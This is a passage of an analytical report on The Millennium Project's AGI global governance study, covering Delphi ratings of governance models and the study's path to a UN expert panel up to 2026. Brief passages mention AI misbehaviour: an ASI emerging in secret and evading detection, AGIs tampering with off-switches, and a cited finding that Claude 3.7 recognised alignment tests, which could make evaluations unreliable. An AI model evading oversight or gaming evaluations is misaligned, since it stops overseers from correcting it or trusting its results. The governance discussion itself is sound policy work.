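Some participants wanted to ban manipulation in any form, including situations that limit people's choices. Another participant replied that promoting healthy behaviour can also count as manipulation. The executive summary adds an exception for "mutual consent", with a weight-loss programme as its example, but participants never rated the exception. EU guidelines similarly allow "lawful persuasion". A system is likely to qualify if it works openly, allows free and informed consent and follows the law, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A weight-loss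 app could therefore send daily encouragement that its users signed up for. Consent is a weaker justification for hidden techniques, because someone who agrees to them in general still can't notice and refuse a particular one.

One participant asked how anyone would know that an AI was persuading them subliminally, and another noted that advertising already uses such techniques. EU law bans subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising, and the guidelines on the AI Act give the example of images flashed too briefly to notice in a video, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. An inspector can find these by checking the recording frame by frame. Manipulation in a conversation is harder to detect because each sentence may look harmless. Regulators would probably have to compare groups of users, for example to see whether people who talk to an AI financial adviser buy riskier products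 than people who get the same facts in a plain list.

The participant who asked about detection suggested banning psychology from training data. This would probably achieve little, since an AGI could still learn persuasion from novels, advertisements or its users' reactions. The ban would also remove knowledge the AGI needs to recognise that someone is in distress.

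## April 2024: results on global governance models and the UN's role

The remaining nine items cover what the UN AGI Agency should be able to do, who should run it and which treaties it should learn from. On average, 51% of respondents gave these items the top rating, which places them between the items on rules built into the AGI and those on licensing, audits and enforcement.

| Item | Top-rating share |
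|---|---|
| Can address and deter dangerous AGI arms races | 66% |
| Management includes AGI experts and ethicists from the public and private sectors | 60% |
| Early warning of ASI | 59% |
| Compliance with a potential UN convention on AGI | 57% |
| Agile enough to adapt to changes in AGI | 56% |
| Clear distinction between AGI governance and ANI governance | 49% |
| Can govern both centralised and decentralised AGI | 47% |
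| Protocols for interactions between AGIs from different countries and companies | 39% |
| Learns from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28% |

### What the agency should do

One participant explained the worry behind the top item: "Who wins in an AGI arms race? The machines." An agency limited to nonmilitary systems could help a little, since a government that knows what its rivals' companies are building has less reason to assume the worst. The item gives the agency no specific means of deterrence, so the 66% shows support for a goal more than for a policy.

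The item on early warning led to one of the few direct exchanges in the published comments. One participant thought ASI might emerge in secret and evade any attempt to detect it in time. Another replied that this was why the agency should look for leading indicators. Looking for them would work only if a hidden ASI left traces, such as unexplained use of computing power, before it became dangerous. Nobody named any indicators, so researchers would have to identify them first.

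No UN convention on AGI existed, so the 57% who gave compliance with one a top rating couldn't know what it would contain. In the executive summary, The Millennium Project changes it to a convention on AI, which could also cover today's chatbots. A convention also conflicts with the wish for an agile agency, because countries often take years to negotiate a treaty and then have to agree again to change it. In The Millennium Project's Phase 1 report, Russell suggested an agency with technical expertise and the power to make its own rules. A convention could then set out general duties and leave the details to the agency, but governments would have to sign up to rules they hadn't seen.

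The item on protocols did badly, even though protocols would directly address the main danger raised in the study. The Millennium Project warns in the executive summary that many AGIs could rewrite their own code, interact and give rise to ASIs that nobody understands. Protocols might, for example, require two companies' AGIs to keep a record that people can read when they negotiate a contract, and to stop when either company tells them to. One participant expected such terms to be hard to put into law.

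A more basic problem with governing decentralised AGI is that a licensing scheme needs an applicant, and an AGI that emerges from the work of many developers has no obvious one.

Learning from weapons treaties got the lowest score of the 41 items, but it comes first in the executive summary's list for the UN. The low score is a bit surprising, because an agency's designers can learn from a treaty's failures as well as its successes. Perhaps respondents thought inspecting warheads had too little in common with inspecting software.

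### The ratings of the five models

The Millennium Project published the full counts for the five governance models. The effectiveness share is the percentage of respondents who chose "high" or "very high". The mean is calculated on a scale from 1 ("very low") to 5 ("very high").

| Model | Very high | High | 50/50 | Low | Very low | Total | Effectiveness share | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
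| TransInstitution with narrow AIs | 30 | 60 | 54 | 27 | 8 | 179 | 51% | 3.43 |
| UN AGI Agency with other bodies | 25 | 60 | 54 | 33 | 12 | 184 | 47% | 3.29 |
| Decentralised AGI that no one owns | 30 | 54 | 57 | 26 | 20 | 187 | 45% | 3.26 |
| Chips in supervised centres | 25 | 50 | 41 | 41 | 23 | 180 | 42% | 3.07 |
| UN agency with two divisions | 25 | 53 | 63 | 26 | 23 | 190 | 41% | 3.16 |

### A TransInstitution with narrow AIs

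A TransInstitution, the jointly run body that Glenn had favoured, would leave routine work to a set of narrow AIs, each responsible for particular requirements. One might check that every AGI identifies itself as AI, while another looks for attempts to tamper with off-switches. The AIs would report continually to the people serving on the TransInstitution and to national agencies.

The best argument for this model is one participant's answer to the open question, which was that people can't keep up with AGI by themselves. In The Millennium Project's Phase 1 report, Domingos described a division of labour in which the governing body's AIs would usually deal with the companies' AIs on their own and would refer anything new to officials.

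A participant who liked the narrow AIs still wondered which humans could oversee millions of AGI developments and uses, and compared the job to one person managing all the world's air traffic. Another doubted that narrow AIs could judge whether an AGI has broken a rule, because that may mean deciding whether it has violated an ethical principle. This person thought narrow AIs could at most supply well-defined indicators. The objection is strong for a vague rule, such as supporting human development, but much weaker for one that software can check, such as a requirement that an AGI disclose that it is an AI.

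The model also does not specify who would sit on the body or how they would vote. One participant thought choosing the members might be harder than building the technology.

### A UN AGI Agency with other bodies

In this model, a UN AGI Agency would lead, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) would manage some functions. The questionnaire doesn't specify which functions, but presumably the ITU would handle technical standards, the WTO would handle trade and the UNDP would help poorer countries.

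One supporter thought nations would trust this arrangement more than a multi-stakeholder body. That is plausible, since governments already belong to these organisations and know how they make decisions, whereas in a TransInstitution they would have to share power with companies and campaigners.

Most of the criticism was about speed. Participants called the existing institutions bureaucratic, politicised and "dangerously slow", and one said they had too many agendas and goals between them. Another thought the result would depend on coordination, and wanted rules for handling disagreements, with a deadline for each decision. A deadline would help if the bodies disagree about who does what, but not much if the member states disagree, because they could let it pass or settle on something meaningless.

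### Decentralised AGI that no one owns

This model, in which AGI emerges from the work of many developers, describes how AGI might develop more than how anyone would govern it. Some participants seem to have judged how likely the model was, and several commented that it would probably happen anyway. A participant who rated it "high" for this reason may not have thought it would keep AGI safe.

The best case for the model came from a participant who wanted AI systems above a certain size to be open source. The participant argued that everyone could then see how AGI was evolving and quickly develop defences against harmful uses, and that no single group could gain too much power. But the argument depends on defenders being able to respond faster than attackers, which is far from certain if anyone can download a dangerous system.

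One opponent objected that "no ownership means no accountability." A more detailed criticism was that open-source developers, companies, governments and militaries would all build AGIs, but with very different resources. The open systems might be trustworthy but individually powerless, while company and government systems would have "colossal powers to act". Decentralised development would then not produce the balance of power its supporters want.

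### The most powerful chips in supervised centres

Under this governance model, countries would put the most powerful training chips (used to build AI models) and inference chips (used to run them) into a limited number of computing centres under international supervision. A treaty would give every member the same right of access. The Millennium Project's *AGI Global Governance Study* (2023), a presentation to its planning committee, credits the idea to Yudkowsky.

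It is attractive because inspectors would know where to look. If AGI needs the most powerful chips, nobody could build it outside the centres. One supporter thought this might be a kind of guarantee, but feared it would also entrench a few privileged companies.

The objections were more detailed:

- Anyone with a high-end gaming computer can already develop AI, so controls would fail unless governments severely restricted computers in general.
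- There's no time to define "most powerful", and tracking chip sales and energy use would be easier.
- Companies would lose the profits that pay for AGI development, and governments would have to hand over capabilities they had built to gain an advantage.
- A few centres holding the world's best chips would be a very attractive target for hackers, and the UN would need the best cybersecurity on earth.

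Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since worked out a stricter version. In MIRI's *Summary* of a draft agreement, countries would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities. A numerical limit like this resolves the complaint about defining "most powerful" and exempts gaming computers. According to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the website of a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, large data centres could stay in place and in private hands. But they could run only permitted AI, such as old models, so companies would still lose the profits from new ones.

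*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt to dangerous AI development under a coalition led by the US and China. The 2023 model would instead give all member countries equal access to the chips, presumably so they could keep developing AI. Its 42% therefore can't count as support for a halt.

### One UN agency with two divisions

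The last governance model is a UN AI agency with one division for ANI, including the most advanced current AI models, and another for AGI. One participant defended the split by comparing ANI to tools and AGI to people, arguing that governments can make laws about tools but should consult people and reach agreements with them. People who don't see AGI as a person could still support the split, since a system that edits its own code needs different checks from one that detects cancer.

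Most of the comments were about the boundary between the two divisions. For example, a company might release a chatbot, which belongs to the ANI division, and improve it every few months until it can do most office jobs unaided. At some point it should move to the AGI division, but the study has no test for AGI that would settle when. The company would prefer whichever division was more lenient, and the divisions might fight over the case or each leave it to the other. One participant expected "competitive jealousies". Another wanted a single division with both kinds of expert, who could sort out borderline cases together.

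One office can apply two sets of rules, so this is compatible with distinguishing AGI governance from ANI governance, which 49% of respondents gave a top rating.

### Is there a winner?

The TransInstitution came first on both measures, but its lead is small. Of the 179 people who rated it, 90 chose "high" or "very high", which is 50.3%. The Millennium Project reported 51% because it added two rounded figures, 17% and 34%. The UN model's reported 47% should be 46.2% for the same reason. The UN model got 85 ratings of "high" or "very high" and the decentralised model got 84, so second and third place are practically tied.

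The means change the order at the bottom. The chip model is fourth by effectiveness share but last by mean, because 64 people rated it low or very low, compared with 49 for the two-division model. The effectiveness share treats "50/50" and "very low" as the same answer, while the mean uses all five. (It does assume that the steps between the answers are equally large.)

The TransInstitution is also the only model with a median of "high", but if one of the 90 had chosen "50/50" instead, its median would have been "50/50", like the other four models.

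If the eight participants known to have a direct stake in the study all rated the TransInstitution "high" and the UN model "50/50" or lower, removing them would put the UN model ahead by 48.3% to 48.0%. This assumption is extreme, and the insiders may well have disagreed with one another, but it shows how few people could decide the order.

In a random sample of 180 people, a share close to 50% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. This panel was self-selected, so even that margin can't be applied to AI experts or diplomats in general. Respondents clearly rated the TransInstitution above the chip model. Its mean was 0.36 higher, and 20% rated it low or very low, compared with 36% for the chip model. The evidence is too weak to rank the three models in between.

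The ratings also should not be treated as votes, because participants did not have to choose between the five models. The models received 412 ratings of "high" or "very high" from at most 229 people, so many participants must have thought that more than one would work.

In its summary, The Millennium Project reports that most of the panel agreed on global and national governance involving all stakeholders, while "some" preferred a decentralised system with less regulation. However, it did not ask participants whether they agreed with the first position. If "some" refers to the 84 people who thought the decentralised model would be effective, the word understates their number, since only 85 thought the UN model would be.

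### The models that participants proposed

The open question asked participants to describe a global model that they thought would work. The Millennium Project considered the answers too rich to condense and printed almost 40 of them. Several copy an existing institution:

| Institution | What participants wanted to copy | Role of the global body |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Each country has its own licences, inspections and penalties | Coordinates the national rules |
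| Medicines | Producers test their products, and regulators monitor them after approval | Monitors the situation and reports on it |
| World Health Organization | A few international standards, with regional and national additions | Sets the shared standards |
| Standards bodies such as ISO | A mark of approval that investors and governments want | Certifies, or leaves this to accredited state organisations |
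| Nuclear control | Limits on dangerous resources, and a treaty that every country signs | Oversees national programmes, with tough sanctions |

The aviation model is closest to the study's own scheme. But in the aviation, medicines and health models as participants described them, the UN doesn't approve anyone's licensing system. Participants who proposed these models may have wanted a weaker agency than the one assumed in the questionnaire.

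Each comparison also has limits. Unlike an aircraft, an AGI could redesign itself between inspections. A regulator can take a harmful drug off the market, but it can't easily recall software that people have already copied. ISO writes standards and leaves certification to others, so the reliability of a certificate depends on the firm that issues it.

Other participants were less interested in a model to copy than in how much power the UN should have. From least to most, they proposed:

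1. **Support.** The UN agency would step in only where citizens and states can't regulate themselves. In a similar proposal, it would monitor AGI and issue warnings but never prevent research.
2. **Standards.** The UN would bring experts together, build consensus and set goals. The participant who suggested this thought that agreement on rules and roles would already be a substantial achievement.
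3. **Investigation.** A specialised agency would track AGI around the world and look into violations of treaties.
4. **Sanctions.** An international protocol would include penalties for countries or developers that break it.

A few respondents addressed voting. One wanted majority rule without vetoes, and rules that expire after a set time. Expiry dates would make the agency more agile, but they would also give opponents of a rule regular chances to end it. Another respondent wanted member states to have equal power, so a country with no AI companies would have as much say as the US.

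Some participants didn't believe in any global model. One expected AGI to come first from unregulated military research. Another thought that no model could work until AGI was mature and its dangers well known, and that until then governments could only track the technology and try out certification. This second view has some merit, since rules for an unknown technology may target the wrong things, but waiting would use up the years that Glenn thought governments needed to set up an agency.

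### Could the UN enforce its rules?

The Millennium Project acknowledges in the executive summary that participants disagreed about how much enforcement power a UN AGI Agency could or should have. Sceptics questioned why the UN would do better with AGI when it hadn't stopped the spread of nuclear weapons or the use of landmines, and couldn't enforce pledges to cut greenhouse gases. One added that inspectors can at least physically examine weapons, whereas AGI would be much harder to check.

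The record of arms control is better than this suggests. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more have the money and engineers to build them, so the treaties may have done a good deal to limit their spread. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a treaty proposal, uses the US–Soviet START agreements as a precedent. Each side wanted to check that the other had decommissioned its weapons, and countries could check the closure of a data centre in the same way. This is a fair reply if AGI needs large data centres, though START had to satisfy only two governments instead of nearly 200.

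One participant wanted governance that steers most behaviour in the right direction without guaranteeing full compliance. That makes sense if an unlicensed AGI would mostly harm its own users, but if a single one could cause human extinction, as the retired OECD specialist feared in Phase 1, a treaty with nine exceptions would be a failure.

The Millennium Project answers the sceptics by pointing to the common existential threat, which explains why people want enforcement but not why it would succeed. Two answers in its Phase 1 report make a better case. Russell argued that because the risks are global, winning the race brings no benefit unless everyone's AGI is safe. The retired OECD specialist thought a shared interest in avoiding extinction was the strongest motive rivals could have for working together.

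The specialist also listed three obstacles: uncertainty about the size of the risk, mistrust, and the huge rewards that countries might expect from being first. The specialist proposed beginning with mutually trusted evidence about the risk, and agreeing on rules among a few countries before trying to include everyone. The US would come first, then the US and China, then others as they develop advanced AI.

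Climate change is a shared threat too, and it hasn't made countries keep their pledges. But a country that burns coal spreads the damage over the whole world, while a country that loses control of an AGI could be among the first victims. Fear could therefore restrain a government that doubts its own engineers, but one that trusts them would worry mainly about its rivals' AGI and might speed up.

Some participants looked for leverage outside the UN. One thought that trade blocs and military alliances have far more influence over research than individual states do, and preferred to set rules sector by sector. A large trade bloc could, for instance, keep unlicensed AGI out of its market, which would hurt a company that wants customers there but not a military programme.

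Another participant wanted the UN Security Council to run a parallel programme for military AI. Unlike an ordinary UN agency, the Council can impose sanctions that bind all member states. But each of its five permanent members, including the US and China, can veto sanctions, so the Council could not sanction an American or Chinese developer without the consent of that developer's own government.

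## 2023 to 2026: how the findings were taken to the UN and what the UN did

Glenn's February 2023 paper reached the UN before any results of the study did. It is on the UN's website as a submission to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that governments adopted in September 2024. The paper included Glenn's seven possible governance models, but no expert answers from Phase 1 or ratings from the Delphi.

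The version on the UN's website still addresses Glenn's recommendations mainly to the EU. He wanted the EU to talk to Interpol about enforcement and to draft its own text for an AGI treaty, which could speed up agreement among other countries. He said a governance system would have to keep up with AGI, work worldwide and exist before AGI did, and he admitted that doing all three seemed impossible. He added that flight and the moon landing had once seemed impossible too, which is a reason to try but doesn't make success more likely.

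### 2024: scenarios and an open letter

On 26 July 2024 The Millennium Project (2024) announced first drafts of the Phase 3 scenarios. Glenn, Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, José Cordeiro and David Wood wrote them. Goertzel was one of the Phase 1 experts, and the other four run the Millennium Project or one of its Nodes. The scenarios therefore develop the ideas of people already involved and don't give an outside view. On its web page about the study, the project describes the scenarios as still in peer review.

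An open letter of 9 September 2024 took the findings to the UN more directly. Its 230 signatories asked Philémon Yang, the incoming president of the General Assembly, for a special session on AGI, a UN convention and a UN agency. Under the UN Charter, a special session needs a request from the Security Council or a majority of member states (97 of 193). Yang couldn't call the session himself, but he could raise the idea with governments.

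According to the letter, participants in the Delphi rated a hybrid multi-stakeholder system as the most likely to succeed. This refers to the TransInstitution with narrow AIs, which did come first, with an effectiveness share of 51%. But "most likely to succeed" gives a better impression than the data support, for three reasons:

- That is only about half of the raters, with a very small lead over the UN model.
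- Participants rated how effective each model would be, which is different from how likely governments are to set it up. Glenn had called a TransInstitution the hardest of his seven models to establish.
- The signatories wanted a UN agency, which belongs to a different model. The letter therefore uses the score of one institution in a request for another.

One possible reply to the last point is that a UN convention might create a TransInstitution, but the Delphi didn't include this combination.

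The project also published the details of Phases 1 and 2 in *State of the Future 20.0*, its 555-page overview of the world's prospects. By the end of October 2024, Glenn was using material from the book in talks with politicians.

### From Seoul to an expert panel

One of those talks was in South Korea. According to *Mini Trip Report Korea* (Glenn, 2024), the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly invited Glenn to speak about the UN's role in the transition to AGI. The Council then adopted a declaration in Seoul that called for a group to write a statement on AGI for the Assembly's president, with the goal of a special session. It asked Glenn to help shape the document. The next day he met members of the Korean parliament and AI executives to discuss a national licensing system for AGI.

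The group became the High-Level Expert Panel on AGI, with Glenn as chair and eight other members:

| Member | Country | Role in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Jerome Glenn (chair) | US | Led it |
| Mariana Todorova | Bulgaria | On the study team |
| Yoshua Bengio | Canada | One of the 55 experts in Phase 1 |
| Stuart Russell | UK and US | One of the 55, and a participant in the Delphi |
| Jaan Tallinn | Estonia | One of the 55 |
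| Renan Araujo | Brazil | None known |
| Joon Ho Kwak | South Korea | None known |
| José Villalobos | Costa Rica | None known |
| Lan Xue | China | None known |

Five of the panel's nine members had contributed to the study, so the panel's agreement with it is not independent confirmation. Tallinn also came from the Future of Life Institute, which helped fund Phase 1, and by 2026 Villalobos was leading the institute's work on a draft treaty.

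The panel was still a reasonable choice. Bengio and Russell are among the best-known AI researchers in the world, and both had argued for regulation long before they joined. But people with their views were likely to recommend strong governance, and the panel had no member like Domingos or Kelley, who had argued against most regulation in Phase 1.

### Does the Council speak for the UN?

The Council dates from 1992 and consists of former presidents of the General Assembly, according to David Wood's blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025). Its members meet every year to discuss how to advance the UN's goals and support the current president. Wood compares it to the British House of Lords, where former members of the House of Commons often show more wisdom than they did in office.

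The comparison makes the Council sound more powerful than it is. The House of Lords can amend and delay laws. Only member states can vote in the General Assembly, and a former president no longer represents it. The Council can advise, and its members know whom to contact, but it can't bind the UN or speak for it. Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026), an opinion piece that strongly supports the expert panel, calls the Council a nonprofit.

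The Millennium Project notes that the panel's members also served in a personal capacity. Xue's name on the report therefore doesn't commit China to anything, and Russell's doesn't commit the US or the UK.

Some of the press, including NDTV in *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*, presented the panel's report as a warning from the United Nations. The mistake is easy to make because the Council's name includes "United Nations General Assembly". It matters because a warning from the UN would suggest that governments had agreed to it.

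### What the panel was asked to write about

The Seoul declaration defined AGI in much the same way as the study, including the ability to edit its own code, but attributed the definition to "most AGI experts". It also adopted the study's distinction between AGI and narrower AI and, like the study, complained that existing work at UNESCO, the OECD and elsewhere neglected AGI.

The panel presented its report to the Council in Bratislava in April 2025. The report uses a looser definition of AGI, like the one on the project's web page, which doesn't require an AGI to edit its own code. This definition is easier to apply but weakens the report's link to the study.

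The panel argues that the matter is urgent because companies and countries are racing to build AGI and putting speed ahead of safety. All nine members thought AGI could arrive before 2030, and setting up national and international rules takes years. The report lists six dangers: irreversible loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure, concentration of power, existential risk, and missing out on AGI's benefits. It also claims that leading developers have no viable way of preventing these risks with high confidence.

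### The four recommendations and the Delphi's scores

The panel wanted the General Assembly to consider four proposals in a session on AGI. The table compares them with the most similar items in the Delphi.

| Proposal | Its purpose | Closest items, with top-rating shares |
|---|---|---|
| Global AGI Observatory | Tracks research and development and gives governments early warnings | Early warning of ASI (59%), independent monitor (38%) |
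| International system of best practices and certification | Certifies that AGI is secure and trustworthy | Security (59%), proof of safety (57%), proof of alignment (50%), national licensing (39%) |
| UN Framework Convention on AGI | Sets shared goals, flexible protocols, levels of risk and red lines | Compliance with a potential UN convention (57%) |
| Feasibility study on a UN AGI Agency | Finds out whether an agency could work | None, since the items assumed that the agency would exist |

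**The Observatory** is the most modest proposal, because it would need no power over anyone. It would use the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI and UNESCO's method for assessing how ready a country is for AI. Neither of the two Delphi items measures support for it. One covers watching for ASI, while the Observatory would begin much earlier, with research that might lead to AGI. The other covers checking whether developers comply with their licences, which the Observatory wouldn't do.

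It would also depend on what developers choose to reveal, unless governments made them report their work. Some of the tracking may happen without the UN. In June 2025 the OECD introduced indicators of AI capability, which *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025) presents as a way to measure progress towards AGI.

In the English text that Wood quotes, the paragraph on **the certification system** repeats an earlier sentence about the need for robust governance and recommends nothing. The Dutch translation, The Millennium Project's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), does the same. The actual proposal appears in the Portuguese translation, The Millennium Project's *Governança da Transição para a Inteligência Artificial Geral* (2025), and on Glenn's slides. Someone presumably pasted in the wrong sentence and corrected it later.

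In the corrected text, an international system would identify best practices and certify the security, development and use of AGI. It would verify that an AGI is aligned with human values, stays under control and doesn't deceive people. The panel doesn't mention continuous audits here, or the study's division of labour between the UN and national licensing authorities, and it seems to want the AGI itself certified.

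One of the panel's footnotes gives a good reason for such audits. It cites tests in which Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.7 often recognised that its alignment was being tested. If an AGI can do the same, good results before certification may be unreliable.

**The Framework Convention** has the clearest source, which is a paper the panel cites in a footnote, not the Delphi. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes a general convention with separate protocols for urgent problems. Under a protocol on security, low-risk AI would need no international rules, higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common safety standards, and very high-risk AI would face the tightest limits. The panel's version also has levels of risk, with standards and licences for some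 systems and joint research facilities for the riskiest.

This structure makes a convention faster and less rigid, because governments can agree on the goals first and add protocols later. But a country can join the convention and stay out of the protocol that would restrict it. The Delphi doesn't help to judge this structure, because participants never rated it.

**The feasibility study** is a more cautious proposal than the open letter, whose signatories had asked for the agency itself. The panel mentions the IAEA as a possible model but considers AGI far more complex than nuclear energy. This caution fits the evidence better than the letter did, since the Delphi never established that participants wanted an agency. But the report isn't consistently cautious, because its conclusion describes the panel's approach as including "a dedicated agency" without mentioning the need to find out first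 whether one is feasible.

The four proposals omit much of what the Delphi's participants liked best, including an off-switch that an AGI cannot disable (75%) and a duty for an AGI to identify itself as AI (74%). The panel may have considered such rules too detailed for the General Assembly, which would be reasonable, and they could go into a protocol later. The proposals also omit the TransInstitution, which the open letter had presented as the winner.

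### After the report

The panel's report became public on 28 May 2025. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced that the General Assembly's president had formally received the report and that official UN briefings should follow within months. Several Nodes helped translate the report, and by November it was available in nine languages.

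In September 2025, Glenn spent a week in New York during the opening of the Assembly's new session. According to *Mini Trip Report* (Glenn, 2025), he discussed the recommendations with members of the Council, and briefings for UN members were still being arranged. Annalena Baerbock, the new president of the Assembly, joined the Council for dinner. They talked about the governance of AGI and the idea that the UN's new scientific panel should have a working group on it. Glenn's account doesn't make clear whether Baerbock supported the idea or only heard about it.

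In the same year Glenn published a book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. It contains the results of both phases, a foreword by Goertzel, a chapter on unresolved issues and a comparison of the participants' answers with AI's. SAFN's *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), an announcement by a network of South Asian futurists, calls it the most extensive international assessment of the subject so far. It may be the most extensive in the number of questions and countries, but that doesn't solve the problems with the panel and the published scores. Some of the praise also comes from people close to the project, such as Wood, who calls Glenn his friend and colleague in his review of the book, dw2's *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (2025).

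In a presentation in November 2025, Glenn asked people to write to their presidents and foreign ministers calling for a General Assembly session on AGI, and to their parliaments calling for national licensing systems. He thought all this should happen within three years.

The campaign then continued through the Club of Rome, known for its 1972 report on the limits to growth. In *A Necessary Precaution*, Fucsko (2026) discusses an open letter issued through the Club that again called for a special session on AGI. Glenn's article for the Club, *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, compares AGI to the nuclear arms race, in which a shared fear led to agreements. The comparison supports talks between rivals, but not necessarily a UN agency, since the US and the Soviet Union negotiated many of their most important agreements with each other.

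By May 2026 there was still no special session, convention or agency. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a presentation to the Council of Presidents, lists the next steps under "For Discussion":

- Member states could request the special session.
- The UN's scientific panel could set up a working group on AGI.
- Villalobos and the Future of Life Institute could draft a treaty on AI and AGI.
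- A "Committee of the Willing" could carry out the feasibility study for an agency.
- The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, could write a model law for licensing the development and use of AGI.

The committee is the most practical of these ideas, because a few interested governments could pay for a study without waiting for the rest. The model law is closest to the original study. A parliament could adopt it without a UN decision, though a country that licenses AGI when its neighbours do not might lose developers to them.

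The same presentation divides AGI into three stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses people in a range of cognitive tasks, and Glenn notes that some people think it already exists. Mid AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself, which he thought possible in two to five years. Later AGI is turning into ASI. What participants rated in 2023 corresponds roughly to mid AGI. The division helps explain why people disagree about whether AGI exists, but it also makes "a convention on AGI" more ambiguous, because governments would have to decide whether the convention covers systems that companies already sell.

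### What the UN set up

While Glenn was asking for institutions for AGI, the UN was building institutions for AI in general. Secretary-General António Guterres's expert advisory body on AI governance published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024 (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals*, 2024). Three days later, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the Compact took up several of the advisory body's recommendations.

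The General Assembly created both institutions on 26 August 2025:

- **The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has 40 experts who serve for three years and assess the evidence about AI, as Geo News' *UN establishes expert panel to guide global governance of AI* (2025) reported. It can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are its co-chairs.
- **The Global Dialogue on AI Governance** brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The Assembly's president launched it in New York on 25 September 2025, and it met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026.

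Neither can make binding rules or inspect a developer. They also deal only with the non-military domain, which is the scope of the Compact according to the draft in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025).

Accounts differ on how much support the two bodies had. The United Nations says that all member states endorsed the resolution. According to the Fair Observer article, the US argued against the scientific panel and didn't support establishing it. Both could be true if the US let the resolution pass without asking for a vote. Earlier, the US had sponsored a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and China had sponsored one on helping countries build their AI capacity, so both have been willing to use the UN for AI. Neither resolution deals specifically with AGI.

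In Geneva on 6 July 2026, Guterres came close to the study's subject without making AGI his theme. He said that AI systems were writing code, acting online and making choices with less and less human oversight, and that existing institutions "are not ready for machines that decide". Geo News (2026) lists what he wanted governments and companies to do:

- agree on common methods for evaluating and verifying risks
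- require proof that AI systems open to children are safe
- create a global fund to give poorer countries skills, data and computing power
- run all data centres on renewable energy by 2030
- ban weapons that select and kill people without human control

He said his biggest concern was military AI, which neither the study nor the Compact covers. The priorities in the news report did not include a convention or agency for AGI. Common methods for verifying risks would still be useful for either, because no agency can certify an AGI until its inspectors agree on how to test it.

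### Does the scientific panel neglect AGI?

The Fair Observer article, from April 2026, argues that the UN is focusing on the wrong kind of AI. It predicts that society will get used to ordinary AI but may not survive an AGI that rewrites its own code and pursues its own objectives. It therefore calls on Guterres to make AGI the scientific panel's main focus, distribute the expert panel's report, and have Bengio start a working group on AGI.

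Bengio confirmed part of the complaint in a message that Glenn quoted to the Council in May. He wrote that there was "unfortunately no AGI working group", though one group did look at misalignment and related security and safety problems. He reported resistance to anything more hypothetical, both from members with ties to industry and from ordinary academics. For example, the panel would mention that AI can deceive people, but not that this might plausibly lead to a loss of control.

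His message also explains the broader agenda. Most members worried much more about current harms, concentration of power, inequality, human rights, the environment and the concerns of the Global South. Bengio agreed that these matter. Such priorities are reasonable for a UN body. The Compact requires balanced geographic representation, and most countries have no company that could build AGI, but today's AI can harm citizens of every country. A scientific panel also has more evidence about existing systems than about future ones.

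The other proposed reforms seem less important than the one Bengio's message points to. A group on misalignment can cover much of what an AGI group would. But if the panel describes deception and leaves out where it might lead, governments get the evidence without the main reason to worry about it. The panel could include loss of control as a disputed possibility and explain who disagrees and why, which would be more useful than leaving it out. Members who consider the risk hypothetical wouldn't have to endorse it.

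### How much influence did the study have?

The expert panel is the best-documented effect of the study. The Millennium Project writes that the Council asked Glenn to form the panel on the basis of the study, and the definition of AGI in the Seoul declaration supports this. But the claim comes from the project itself, and Glenn's report from Korea doesn't explain why the Council invited him. His contacts and reputation may have mattered as much as the study's results.

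The Delphi's influence on the panel's recommendations is harder to find. The footnotes in the body of the panel's report cite research on deceptive AI, the Canadian proposal for a convention and articles on red lines, but not the Delphi. Glenn had already called for an AGI treaty and a global governance system in February 2023, so these ideas can't have originated with the Delphi. It may have made him more confident in them or given them more weight with the Council.

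The documented source of the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue is Guterres's advisory body, which published an interim report in December 2023, while the Delphi was still open. The scientific panel somewhat resembles the Delphi's proposal for a monitor modelled on the UN's climate panel, but Glenn and others had already compared AI governance to the climate panel. Glenn's submission to the Compact might have influenced someone who read it, but there is no sign of this in what governments agreed, which was neither a treaty nor an agency.

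On 3 December 2024, Yang sent out a letter, which the UN lists as *Letter from President General Assembly on AI Consultations* (2024). The Compact had already committed governments to the panel and the dialogue, and they had to consult one another about how both would work. That is enough to explain the letter, so its timing, three months after the open letter with 230 signatories, does not show that it was a response.

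Glenn's own presentations also make little use of the Delphi's results. In his slides for the Council in May 2026, he quotes the heads of AI companies and a different survey of AI researchers, but none of the Delphi's percentages. One slide gives seven reasons why AGI could cause more unemployment than earlier technologies, all from his February 2023 paper.
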